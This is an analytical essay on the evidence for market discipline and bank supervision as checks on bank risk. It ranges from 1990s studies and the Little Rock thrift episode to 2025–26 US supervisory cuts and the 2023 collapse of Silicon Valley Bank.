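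The more favourable result in *Do Stock Markets Discipline US Bank Holding Companies* came from a different kind of signal. The study treated a bank as warned when its share price was much more volatile than those of the best-performing similar banks. Managers may find it easier to act on an unfavourable comparison with their rivals than on one bad quarter. But the study concerns the stock market, and shareholders do not always want less risk.

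Nier and Baumann looked for the anticipatory restraint that Bliss and Flannery could not observe. If managers fear that investors will punish them for taking risks, banks that are more exposed to investors should be safer from the start. Nier and Baumann tested this with data on 729 listed banks in 32 countries from 1993 to 2000, examining what determined how much capital each bank held for a given amount of risk.

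They measured exposure to investors in several ways, including how much information a bank disclosed and the share of its deposits that came from other banks, which insurance seldom covers. They also scored the generosity of each country's deposit insurance and used a rating agency's opinion of whether the government would rescue the bank. Their results suggested that moral hazard was real and that market discipline reduced the risk of insolvency. According to Cubillas and colleagues, the later published version found that market discipline increased banks' capital buffers.

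This is probably the best evidence here that market discipline affects behaviour, but some of the measures barely changed over the period, so the study relies heavily on comparisons between banks and countries. A country that requires good disclosure may also have better courts, accountants or supervisors, and these could be why its banks hold more capital. The data also end in 2000, well before the 2008 financial crisis, which was the most severe test of whether lenders to banks were paying attention.

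### What did markets signal before the crisis of 2007–09?

Conditions for market discipline were unusually good in the years before the crisis, so investors had a good chance of detecting excessive risk. Min (2015), in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline*, describes how regulators had spent two decades encouraging banks to disclose more and to borrow from uninsured creditors. A large "shadow banking" system had also grown up, which lent mainly through capital markets and outside the rules for ordinary banks. Its investors were mostly professional institutions, had little government protection, and could rely on specialists such as credit-rating agencies to assess risk.

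Investors and depositors did not detect the risk in time. Min examined the interest rates on banks' uninsured deposits, subordinated debt and loans to one another. He also looked at the prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of mortgages or other loans. According to Min, none of the important indicators showed raised risk until the crisis had begun, even though there had been ample public evidence of it since as early as 2005, both at particular firms and across the system. The same markets became extremely sensitive to risk after July 2007, when it was too late for supervisors to use the warning.

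Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, was a prominent believer in the ability of financial firms to police one another. On 23 October 2008 he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself especially, were in a state of "shocked disbelief". He described the watch that firms keep on their trading partners as a central pillar of financial stability, and said that it had failed that year. He said this was partly because firms' risk models mostly used data from the previous two decades, a period of euphoria.

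Greenspan's testimony matters mainly because it shows that an influential official had expected self-interest to restrain risk more than it did. It doesn't establish why monitoring failed. One possibility is that investors relied on mistaken models. If most of them used similar data from good years, more disclosure would have given them more figures to misread. Hirtle's *Public Disclosure and Risk-adjusted Performance at Bank Holding Companies* is consistent with this explanation. Bank holding companies that disclosed more usually went on to earn better returns for the risk they took, especially if they did a lot of trading, but this advantage did not appear during the crisis.

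Another explanation, from Min, is that market discipline relies on the wrong people. Much of a bank's uninsured funding consists of what he calls money instruments, whose buyers generally pay little attention to risk. Shareholders pay attention to risk, but during a boom they may want the bank to take more.

Lenders who can withdraw their money at short notice may see little need to study a bank, which is a serious challenge to Hellwig's account of why depositors would watch one. It also complicates Nier and Baumann's use of lending between banks as a source of discipline. A bank that depends on such lending might hold more capital because it fears a sudden withdrawal, even if its lenders are not examining its loans.

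### Had guarantees already dulled the market?

Supporters of market discipline reasonably reply that the crisis was not a fair test, because creditors of the largest banks had expected a rescue since long before 2007.

There is good evidence that guarantees weaken monitoring. Nier and Baumann describe research by Gropp, Vesala and Vulpes that used a rating agency's five-point scale for the likelihood of a bailout. Riskier banks paid higher yields on their subordinated debt, except in the two categories where a bailout was most likely.

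Acharya, Anginer and Warburton found a similar pattern in the United States in *The End of Market Discipline?*, which used bonds traded between 1990 and 2012. Financial companies generally paid more to borrow if they were riskier, but the largest ones did not. Large companies in other industries had no such advantage. They estimated that the expectation of government support saved the largest financial companies roughly 0.3 percentage points a year in interest on average, and more than one point at the height of the crisis. A saving of 0.3 points on $1 trillion of debt would be $3 billion a year.

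Any estimate of how much a guarantee lowers a large bank's borrowing costs depends on what the bank would pay without it, which nobody can observe. Large banks may also borrow more cheaply for other reasons, such as their bonds being easier to sell. Comparing banks with other industries helps separate these effects, and ease of trading alone is a weaker explanation for the lack of a link between risk and yield. But the estimates do not settle whether guarantees were the reason bond yields gave no warning of risk before 2007.

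Min rejects that explanation because of the timing. If guarantees had made the market less sensitive to risk, he argues, it should have reacted weakly both before and during the crisis. Instead, it barely reacted until July 2007 and then reacted extremely strongly.

A simple calculation helps to judge this argument. The extra interest that a lender needs in order to break even on a risky loan is roughly

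*chance of default × share of the loan lost × chance of no rescue*

Suppose lenders expect to lose half their money in a default and think a rescue is as likely as not. If they put the chance of default at 0.1 per cent a year, they need 0.025 percentage points of extra interest, compared with 0.05 if no rescue were possible, so the guarantee makes almost no visible difference. If they raise the chance of default to 4 per cent, they need 1 point, compared with 2 without the guarantee. A market can therefore react sharply to a crisis even when a guarantee halves its reaction, and Min's evidence does not show that guarantees were unimportant.

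The change in July 2007 is harder to explain by guarantees alone. Lenders who had known all along that the chance of default was 4 per cent would have accepted 0.05 points only if they were 97.5 per cent sure of a rescue. They would then have needed a reason to lose that confidence in July 2007, but the US government did not let Lehman Brothers fail until September 2008, more than a year later. Prices had also been calm in the parts of shadow banking that had little government protection. It therefore seems likely that investors misjudged the risk and that guarantees made the largest banks' borrowing even cheaper. Removing the guarantees would end that extra discount but might do little to correct investors' misjudgement.

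### Making creditors bear the losses

Several reforms are meant to restore market discipline by ensuring that some creditors lose money if a large bank fails. In the 1990s, Calomiris proposed one of the strictest. Every large bank would have to keep issuing subordinated debt worth about 2 per cent of its assets, and it could not pay more than half a percentage point above the rate on safe government debt. If investors demanded 0.8 points, the bank could not replace its old debt as it matured and would have to reduce its risk or shrink.

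The cap addresses the weakness that Bliss and Flannery identified, because managers could not simply pay more and carry on. Congress adopted a much milder requirement in 1999. According to Bliss and Flannery, the law required the 50 largest insured banks, if they had national charters, to have at least one outstanding debt issue rated A or better.

The proposal depends on investors noticing risk early. By Min's account, the yields on banks' subordinated debt gave no warning before the crisis, so a cap on yields would probably not have restrained the large banks in 2005 or 2006, when it would have been most useful. The market for this debt was also small. Furlong and Williams put the total for US bank holding companies at about $103 billion at the end of 1998, compared with $907 billion of shares. Nier and Baumann gave up on including subordinated debt in their international study, partly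 because only about 60 per cent of the banks reported a figure, and almost a third of those figures were zero. A compulsory market would be larger, but its prices might still move for reasons unrelated to risk.

Contingent convertible bonds pay interest like ordinary bonds until the bank's capital falls below a set level, when they either turn into shares or lose their value. The bank then has less debt and more capital without having to find new investors during a crisis.

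The terms of convertible bonds strongly affect shareholders' incentives. A bank might have assets of 100, ordinary debts of 90, convertible bonds of 5 and shareholders' capital of 5. A loss of 4 then triggers the bonds. If the bonds are written off, the bank has assets of 96 and debts of 90, so the shareholders own 6, which is 1 more than before the loss. If the bondholders instead receive five-sixths of the shares, the original shareholders are left with 1, which gives them good reason to avoid the loss. Credit Suisse had bonds that could be written off, and this became important when the bank got into trouble in 2023.

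Regulators have relied more on ordinary long-term debt. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities in the major economies, set a standard for the largest global banks. Since 2022 most of them have needed capital and eligible long-term debt worth at least 18 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. If such a bank fails, the authorities can rebuild its capital at its investors' expense by cancelling the debt or converting it into shares, which is known as a bail-in.

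Holders of long-term debt cannot all demand repayment in a panic, which is an advantage, but it also gives them less power over the bank. Calomiris observed in the discussion of Bliss and Flannery's study that bondholders cannot run and find it hard to enforce the conditions in their contracts. They can sell their bonds, but the bank keeps the money and is affected only when it next needs to borrow. Min is more broadly sceptical, and thinks that reducing the expectation of bailouts, issuing more long-term debt and improving transparency are all unlikely to deliver the promised benefits and might make the system less stable. He would rely more on higher capital requirements and on making the largest institutions smaller and simpler.

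Even if long-term bondholders monitor banks poorly, their debt can still absorb losses. This reduces the government's need to use public money, which makes its promise not to rescue creditors easier to believe.

Resolution plans are also meant to create the conditions for market discipline through supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large US banks to explain how they could be wound up in an orderly way. Regulators are involved at every stage and can restrict a bank that fails to correct a bad plan. While planning, a bank may discover, for instance, that a vital payment service depends on a subsidiary that would close in a bankruptcy, and have time to move the service.

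The FSB concluded in *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021) that large banks had become more resilient, that authorities had more credible ways to deal with a failing one, and that the benefits of the reforms exceeded their costs. The largest banks' funding advantage had declined since the crisis but had not disappeared. The FSB also found that obstacles to winding up large banks remained and that governments had continued to support some failing banks.

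That evaluation could measure banks' preparations and investors' expectations, but no global bank had yet failed under the new arrangements. Governments had also rescued many creditors in 2008, and the findings of Cubillas and colleagues suggest that such rescues leave depositors less watchful. Until Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse got into difficulty in March 2023, creditors had little evidence about whether officials would impose losses during a panic.

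## Do bank supervisors restrain risk better?

Banks take less risk when supervisors watch them closely, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that investors change what managers do. But most of the evidence on supervision comes from small and medium-sized banks, and supervisors share some of investors' failings, including a tendency to relax during a boom.

### How supervisors deal with a bank

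American supervisors generally rate a bank once a year, after an examination. Dedicated teams also monitor the largest banks continuously. Under the CAMELS system, examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also use their judgement to give an overall score, which need not be the average of the six. The Federal Reserve rates large bank holding companies separately, on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

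A poor score has consequences even if supervisors issue no order. Tarullo mentions that the bank pays higher deposit insurance premiums and must seek approval before changing directors or senior managers. Since 1999, a commercial bank has also needed an overall score of 1 or 2 to belong to the same group as an investment bank.

Most of what examiners tell a bank in private is not legally binding, but banks usually comply because refusing can lead to a lower rating or a formal order. They are especially diligent when they have applied to merge, since supervisors can delay the deal. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, officials let many insolvent lenders stay open. Congress then limited supervisors' freedom to wait by requiring them to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls through set levels.

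### What the rules miss

Bank rules have to use proxies for the risk of failure because regulators can't measure that risk directly, the way an environmental agency can measure a factory's pollution. Tarullo, who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve after the 2007–09 crisis, therefore expects supervisors to catch the risks that the rules miss.

His clearest example concerns credit lines, which are promises to lend to a customer on request. The first Basel capital rules required no capital against lines of up to a year and gave longer ones a weight of 50 per cent. Banks responded by offering many lines that lasted just under a year. A customer is more likely to draw on such a line than on one that expires in a month, so the typical line of up to a year became riskier but still required no capital. Outsiders could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York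 noticed and wrote about it.

Regulators later imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that the bank will honour them. Banks do not formally report these lines to regulators, so someone has to be inside the bank to find them.

The rules also assume that banks do their work competently. The capital requirement for a mortgage assumes that the lender checked whether the borrower could afford it. If the lender did not, the requirement is the same but the borrower is more likely to default.

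Regulators could allow for all of this in advance by setting much higher capital requirements and doing without supervisors. Min would rely on higher capital rather than on market discipline. Tarullo accepts that a moderate increase might be prudent, but argues that one large enough to replace supervision would greatly reduce lending or drive it to firms outside the rules. If supervisors can find the few banks that are exploiting a gap, they can ask more of those banks alone, which costs less than asking more of every bank.

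### When the supervisors left Little Rock

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that are large or in trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as though supervision caused the trouble. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) avoided this problem in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* by studying the relocation of a supervisory office, which left hundreds of lenders almost unsupervised.

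The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states. Thrifts took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas, chiefly because Dallas was easier to reach. It offered its staff poor relocation terms, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Those who stayed included only two field supervisors, who divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

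The rules for federally chartered thrifts did not change, and the reasons for the move were unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare how risk changed at these thrifts with how it changed at thrifts in other districts. This comparison removes the effects of any permanent difference between the two groups and of any national trend that affected both.

Their main measure of risk was the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property loans, development loans and certain subsidiaries, most of which Congress had only recently opened to thrifts. After the move, this share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the unsupervised district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and differences between the thrifts. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. This was dangerous because thrifts' capital, on a strict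 measure, averaged less than 1 per cent of assets in the mid-1980s, so a 15 per cent loss on those extra loans would have wiped it out.

The unsupervised thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster than the others. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly because of items such as goodwill and deferred losses, so an investor relying on the published accounts would have thought they were getting safer. Without these items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets compared with thrifts elsewhere.

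The effect also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states where oil mattered little, so the falling price of oil, on which Texas and Louisiana depended heavily, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the district where thrifts went unsupervised, similar commercial banks, which answered to different supervisors, showed no comparable increase in risky lending. In early 1986, 250 supervisors and examiners came from other districts for a six-week round of inspections, and the thrifts stopped adding risk.

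Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the extra risk led to about 24 more failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. These estimates are rough because they applied the relationship between risk and failure in other districts and assumed an average cost for each failure. The evidence that officials closed insolvent thrifts late is more direct. Thrifts that failed in the district were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been short of required capital a year earlier. After adjusting for other differences, the cost of a failure as a share of the thrift's assets was about 30 percentage points higher in the district. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same broad conclusions.

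Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* quotes the two economists' argument that modern supervisors should matter because even this one did, though many people at the time considered it the least effective in the country. That seems reasonable, but the study compares some supervision with almost none, so it does not measure how much a bank's behaviour would change if its supervisory team shrank from 40 people to 30.

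### More hours and stricter examiners

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) came closer to answering that question by using records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts. The five largest firms in each district receive 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than firms of similar size outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A bank with $30 billion in assets might be among the top five in one district but not in another, depending on which other banks have their headquarters there.

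Hirtle and colleagues compared such banks and found that those with more supervision had safer loans and steadier results, and suffered less in downturns. They grew as fast as the others and were just as profitable. The method cannot rule out every other explanation, since being one of the leading banks in a region may affect a bank in ways unrelated to supervision.

If reducing risk costs banks nothing, it is also puzzling that they would need supervisors to make them do it. Hirtle and Kovner suggest that supervisors may spread good practice between banks, or strengthen risk managers in arguments with colleagues who care more about this year's profits. If the second suggestion is right, supervision works partly by changing who wins those arguments, which bondholders are poorly placed to do.

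Examiners' strictness matters as well as their hours. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared ratings from state and federal examiners, who take turns at the same banks under fixed rules. Since the bank is the same, a change in its rating when the other agency arrives probably reflects the examiner. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Kandrac and Schlusche describe a further finding, that banks with a lenient supervisor put off corrective action until a stricter one arrived. Both supervisors enforced the same rules, so a bank's incentives depended heavily on which one was enforcing them.

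*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors usually saw a bank's failure coming. During the 2007–09 crisis, stricter supervision made troubled banks admit more of their losses, pay out less to shareholders and close sooner. This reduced lending, but it also reduced the cost to the deposit insurer, so supervisors can be useful even when they fail to save a bank.

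Distance seems to weaken supervision. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied banks whose regulator had closed its nearby field offices. Those banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same places, which increased their risk of failure. This may be because nearby supervisors learn things that a bank's reports do not show.

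The evidence is more mixed on whether this safety reduces lending. Hirtle and Kovner report that when the European Union moved its large banks under a single, stricter supervisor from 2014, risk fell but so did the supply of credit, at least at first. Unexpected inspections led small Italian banks to lend less to troubled firms, but their overall lending recovered within several quarters as they lent more to healthier firms.

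In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz found that banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 per cent after the US abolished its Office of Thrift Supervision and moved them to stricter supervisors. The increase was largest at well-capitalised banks and at those that had changed how they were run. Stricter supervision may therefore lead some banks to lend better, although a bank with little capital to spare is more likely to cut back.

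### Do these findings apply to the largest banks?

None of these comparisons is a good test for a bank the size of JPMorgan Chase. The thrifts in the Little Rock district were mostly small lenders in a simple business, and a newly arrived examiner could recognise a risky property loan. The method of Hirtle and colleagues doesn't work for the country's five largest banks, because each is also among the five largest in its district and no bank outside the top five is of similar size. The study of alternating examiners covers state-chartered banks, but the biggest commercial banks have national charters.

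The largest banks have also become much harder to supervise. Tarullo calculates that the combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. Over roughly the same period, the number of examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rose by only about 27 per cent, and the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff by about half. A supervisor who once read loan files may now have to judge how well a bank uses derivatives to protect itself from changes in interest rates.

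After the 2007–09 crisis, the Federal Reserve set up a special supervision programme for the largest banks, which now covers eight. Senior supervisors from different cities meet economists and market specialists, compare what they have seen, and can raise a concern informally before taking it to the bank. Tarullo thinks this programme is better placed than ordinary supervision to find new risks, but he finds its success hard to judge, and some participants told him that it had become rigid. The best evidence that supervision restrains risk at the largest banks is therefore indirect. The effect found at smaller banks probably exists in some form at the largest ones too, but nobody has measured its size there.

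### The case for disclosure over supervisory power

Barth, Caprio and Levine's *Bank Regulation and Supervision* (2004) is probably the best-known empirical challenge to supervision. They surveyed banking rules and supervisory powers in 107 countries and compared them with each country's bank performance. They concluded that the most effective policies forced banks to disclose accurate information and encouraged private investors to control them, and that giving officials more power did not reliably help. They called the results tentative, but warned governments against relying too heavily on direct supervision.

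Their finding is a useful warning that a powerful supervisor is not necessarily a good one, particularly where officials are corrupt or politicians direct bank lending. But comparing countries cannot easily show what caused what, since a government might give its supervisors more power because its banks are weak. Nier and Baumann's evidence for market discipline has the same problem.

A survey of legal powers is also weak evidence of whether supervisors use them. Supervisors in the Little Rock district had the same powers after the move as before, so an index of powers would have recorded no change. Yet risk rose sharply because hardly any supervisors were left to use those powers. Research on securities regulators also suggests that resources matter. Hirtle and Kovner cite Jackson and Roe's finding that countries that spent more on public enforcement tended to have stronger capital markets.

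Barth and his co-authors also wrote before 2007, when investors in the United States missed the rise in risk despite having plenty of information. That weakens the case for applying their comparison to the largest American banks, but it does not refute the comparison itself, which covers many countries with far poorer disclosure.

Supervisors can also help investors by publishing what they find. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested how the largest banks would fare in a deeper recession and, breaking with its tradition of secrecy, released the results for each bank. According to Hirtle and Kovner, several studies found that these and later tests gave investors new information. Current and former bankers and supervisors told the researchers Kohn and Liang that banks had improved their planning largely because the Federal Reserve also published its opinion of their internal processes, which exposed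 them to public criticism.

### Capture and political pressure

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied supervisors' careers and found, as Hirtle and Kovner recount, that movement between supervisors and banks was greatest, in both directions, when enforcement was most active. This is evidence against critics' common suspicion that supervisors go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. If that were so, more supervisors should leave for banks when enforcement is lax, because banks would be rewarding them for leniency. Lucca and his colleagues inferred that banks hire supervisors for their expertise, which becomes more valuable when rules are strictly enforced. The finding does not rule out that supervisors who spend years at one bank come to see its problems as its managers do, since employment records would not show this.

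The study of alternating examiners also found no sign that career ambitions explained state examiners' leniency, and the examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy. A weak bank still escapes discipline when a supervisor spares it because the town needs loans rather than for personal gain.

Similar pressure operates nationally. In January 2006 the federal agencies proposed guidance to restrain banks that were lending heavily on commercial property. The banks objected, and at a hearing that September members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would harm growth. Tarullo notes that more than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after large losses on such loans. Later research found that the guidance reduced this lending at the banks it targeted, though they may have taken risks elsewhere.

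In normal times, few people press for less lending, because borrowers want loans now, insured depositors are safe, and a crisis may be years away. In recent research cited by Tarullo, Beyhaghi and colleagues used confidential data to show that examiners become stricter after a crisis and more permissive as the economy expands. Crockett saw a similar pattern in markets, where the price of risk is lowest near the peak of a boom. Supervision and market discipline may therefore weaken at the same time, in which case having both offers less protection than it appears to.

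### Why supervisors keep missing things

Tarullo accepts that supervision makes banks safer, but he expects serious failures to recur even when the people in charge want strict supervision. The supervisory lapses that preceded the 2023 bank failures, for instance, continued under appointees of both parties.

His first reason is that supervisors' mistakes are far more visible when they are too harsh than when they are too lenient. A bank that thinks its supervisor is too harsh can complain to senior officials or a friendly member of Congress. But if the supervisor overlooks a flaw in the bank's risk model, neither the public nor the supervisor's superiors are likely to know until a shock exposes it, perhaps years later.

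Attempts to manage supervisors can then make the problem worse. Agency leaders cannot watch what examiners do every day, so they set priorities, which accumulate over time into a checklist. An examiner who completes it has done what the agency asked and has some protection if the bank later fails. Leaving an item unfinished to follow up something odd risks a reprimand, or an embarrassing refusal if the examiner asks for a formal order. Tarullo has asked many supervisors over the years why fear of a future bank failure does not outweigh these risks. They generally answered that any one bank will probably not fail, whereas displeasing agency leaders hurts a career immediately.

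The checklist discourages the independent judgement that justifies having supervisors as well as rules. It can also make supervisors petty, because an examiner who wants to show diligence may demand fixes for small faults in listed items. Banks can therefore have some reason to complain about needless demands while supervisors miss a larger danger.

This argument explains well how able and honest people could miss something important, but it rests on a few failures and on conversations that Tarullo calls unscientific. He also admits that the public almost never hears about a bank that supervisors steered away from trouble. The statistical studies include some of those successes and find a benefit on average. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because supervisors may reduce everyday risk at many banks and still miss the unfamiliar danger that brings down a large one.

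Some reformers would use market prices to correct examiners' incentives. Henderson and Tung proposed in 2012 to pay examiners a bonus linked to the price of a bundle of their bank's shares and bonds. Tarullo objects that prices cannot reflect information investors lack, which is what examiners are supposed to find, and that a bank may fail long after the responsible examiner has left. He puts more hope in AI models that would search supervisory and market data for unusual patterns, with a named supervisor required to investigate each warning and record the outcome. That would make it harder to ignore a concern that was not on the checklist, though he acknowledges that its success is speculative.

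### The reduction of US supervision in 2025–26

Since 2025, President Trump's appointees have narrowed American bank supervision. The Wall Street Journal reported that October that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent. The same month, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed a rule on when supervisors may criticise a bank. A practice would generally count as "unsafe or unsound" only if continuing it were likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances. The proposal also covers the confidential supervisory criticisms known as Matters Requiring Attention. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, but Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has indicated that the Federal Reserve follows the same standard.

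Bowman's stated reason is that supervisors had spent too much effort on "processes" and "documentation" and should concentrate on financial risks. Tarullo partly agrees. He accepts that supervisors have sometimes insisted on a particular procedure when a bank's own worked just as well, and that attention to procedure can distract them from a bank's financial position.

But Tarullo calls the new approach "badly misguided" because financial risks often begin with weak processes. For example, banks use internal models to calculate the capital they need against some of their trading. If supervisors treat checking those models as a "process" and stop doing it, a bank could report plenty of capital while holding too little. By the time the financial harm was clear, it might be too late to correct. Tarullo also describes this kind of change as stealth deregulation. The agencies would have to publish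 a proposal and invite comments before lowering a capital requirement, but they can tell examiners to be less demanding without doing either.

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank with deficient governance and controls can count as "well managed" if its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. This change gives most weight to the figures that looked healthy at the unsupervised thrifts of the 1980s. In April 2026 the Fed also began to require specific approval for reviews that compare the same activity across several banks. Tarullo thinks some limit on these reviews was justified, since supervisors could use them to impose uniform procedures. But the reviews are one of the few ways to notice that many banks are making the same mistake.

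The agencies may also have lost much of their independence from the president. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the law that stopped a president from dismissing Federal Trade Commission members without cause. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, but *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, appears to exempt the Federal Reserve. If he is right, the heads of two of the three federal bank supervisors will have even more reason to share a president's preference for growth before the next election.

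Tarullo, writing after those rulings, still described the October rule as a proposal, but the agencies had already changed much of their practice. It is too early to measure the effect on banks. Losing experienced staff is some cause for concern, since supervision in Little Rock took more than two years to rebuild, but the Federal Reserve is keeping far more than two supervisors. Banks may lend a little more at no great risk if the cuts mainly remove needless paperwork, but if examiners stop looking at how banks measure and control their risks, the published capital ratios may not show it.

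## What did the bank failures of 2023 show about both?

Investors and supervisors had about a year's warning that Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was in danger, but neither made it change course before its depositors fled in March 2023. Signature Bank failed two days after SVB, and First Republic on 1 May. By nominal assets, the three were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history, as Tarullo notes, although none had been among the country's dozen largest banks. Also in March, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover of Credit Suisse, a far larger bank whose troubles had been public for years.

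### A year of warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's customers were mainly technology companies and their investors. They deposited so much money during the boom that the bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. SVB put much of it into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. The bonds were almost certain to pay out in full, but they paid low fixed rates, so their market price fell when interest rates rose in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* gives an average duration of 6.2 years for the bonds that SVB intended to hold until they matured. At that duration, a rise of one percentage point in long-term rates would reduce their price by roughly 6 per cent, or about $6 billion on the $98 billion of these bonds that SVB held at the end of 2021.

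Accounting rules let a bank keep bonds it plans to hold to maturity on its balance sheet at cost and disclose the fall in market value separately. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), SVB's unrealised loss on these bonds grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, when its entire capital was $15.5 billion. It had another $2.5 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it was willing to sell. The bank could have waited for its bonds to mature if its depositors had stayed, but 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 per cent at similar banks.

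Outsiders could work out most of this. Kupiec (2023) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate that SVB reported the market value of its bonds every quarter. Supervisors could also see the bank's internal tests and question its managers. The table compares what outsiders and supervisors did, according to the Inspector General and the Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review.

| Period | Investors and depositors | Supervisors |
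|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Deposits grow quickly. Credit ratings stay stable. | Examiners warn in 2019 that the bank's funding could prove volatile, but still rate its liquidity "strong". Hours of scheduled supervision fall by over 40 per cent. |
| 2021 | The share price peaks on 15 November. | Examiners plan an enforcement agreement over information technology, then drop it. In November they issue six findings on liquidity. |
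| January–June 2022 | Bets against the shares increase from April. | Examiners criticise the board, risk management and internal audit. Fed analysts put the bank's parent on a watch list. |
| July–December 2022 | The shares fall by almost 30 per cent after an earnings call. | Supervisors downgrade the bank in August and plan another enforcement agreement. In November they issue their first formal finding on interest rate risk. |
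| January–7 March 2023 | On 1 March, 12 analysts rate the shares "buy", 11 "hold" and one "sell". | Staff tell the Fed's governors that unrealised losses had reached 110 per cent of capital. The agreement is still a draft. |
| 8–10 March 2023 | SVB announces a loss and seeks new capital. Customers withdraw $42 billion the next day and ask for $100 billion more the day after. | California's regulator closes the bank, which has 31 open supervisory findings. |

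SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the April review. Only one concerned interest rate risk, while more than a dozen concerned technology, data or cybersecurity. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but raised them only as advice. In August 2022, two months after Fed analysts had warned about the bond losses, examiners still described SVB's large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds as a source of safety in their letter to the bank.

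When supervisors did recognise a problem, they were slow to act on it. In late 2021 they considered downgrading SVB but postponed the decision, partly because another Fed team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. In August 2022 they planned an enforcement agreement, which needed contributions from San Francisco, Washington and the California regulator and was still unfinished more than seven months later. Meanwhile, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. The shortfall broke a binding rule and should have led to an order for immediate action, but supervisors accepted that it was an "operational" matter.

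SVB's managers had reasons to delay too. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. When the bank exceeded its own limit on interest rate risk in April 2022, they changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates. Any influence shareholders had through pay encouraged managers to protect profits.

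### Why the run restrained nobody in time

The run was a kind of market discipline, because depositors punished SVB for a risk it had actually taken, but it came too late to prevent that risk. SVB had bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021, and its published accounts had shown growing losses for a year before the run. Short sellers had noticed, but the bank did not depend on them for funding. Its depositors mostly stayed in 2022, and the withdrawals that year came largely from companies spending their cash as new investment became scarce.

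On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. By then the request confirmed that the bank was in trouble, even though investors worried about a weak bank would normally want it to raise capital. Silvergate, another bank, said the same day that it would close.

Depositors then had good reason to withdraw their money at the same time. If SVB sold any of the bonds it had promised to hold to maturity, it would generally have to value all of them at market prices, which would have wiped out nearly all its capital. Each depositor's money was therefore fairly safe only as long as the others stayed. Withdrawals made or requested on 9 and 10 March came to about 85 per cent of deposits. In 2008, by comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

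The April 2023 review said that social media had fuelled the run, but a later analysis for the Federal Reserve found no evidence of this. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 96 per cent of the social media discussion appeared after failure had become inevitable. This doesn't rule out private warnings, since many of SVB's customers shared the same venture capital investors, who could alert dozens of companies with a few messages.

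The run also hurt banks that had not made SVB's decisions. Signature's depositors fled on the day SVB closed. First Republic's customers withdrew over $100 billion that month, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*, and the authorities eventually sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase. Like SVB, First Republic had many uninsured deposits and had lost heavily on low-rate assets, so its depositors had reason to leave.

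### What depositors may now expect

On Sunday 12 March the US authorities announced that they would protect all depositors at SVB and Signature, including the uninsured, but not shareholders. They feared that large depositors would otherwise leave other regional banks on Monday morning. By May the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated the insurance fund's loss on SVB at $16.1 billion. If uninsured depositors had borne it all, they would have lost about a tenth of their money and had to wait for some of the rest.

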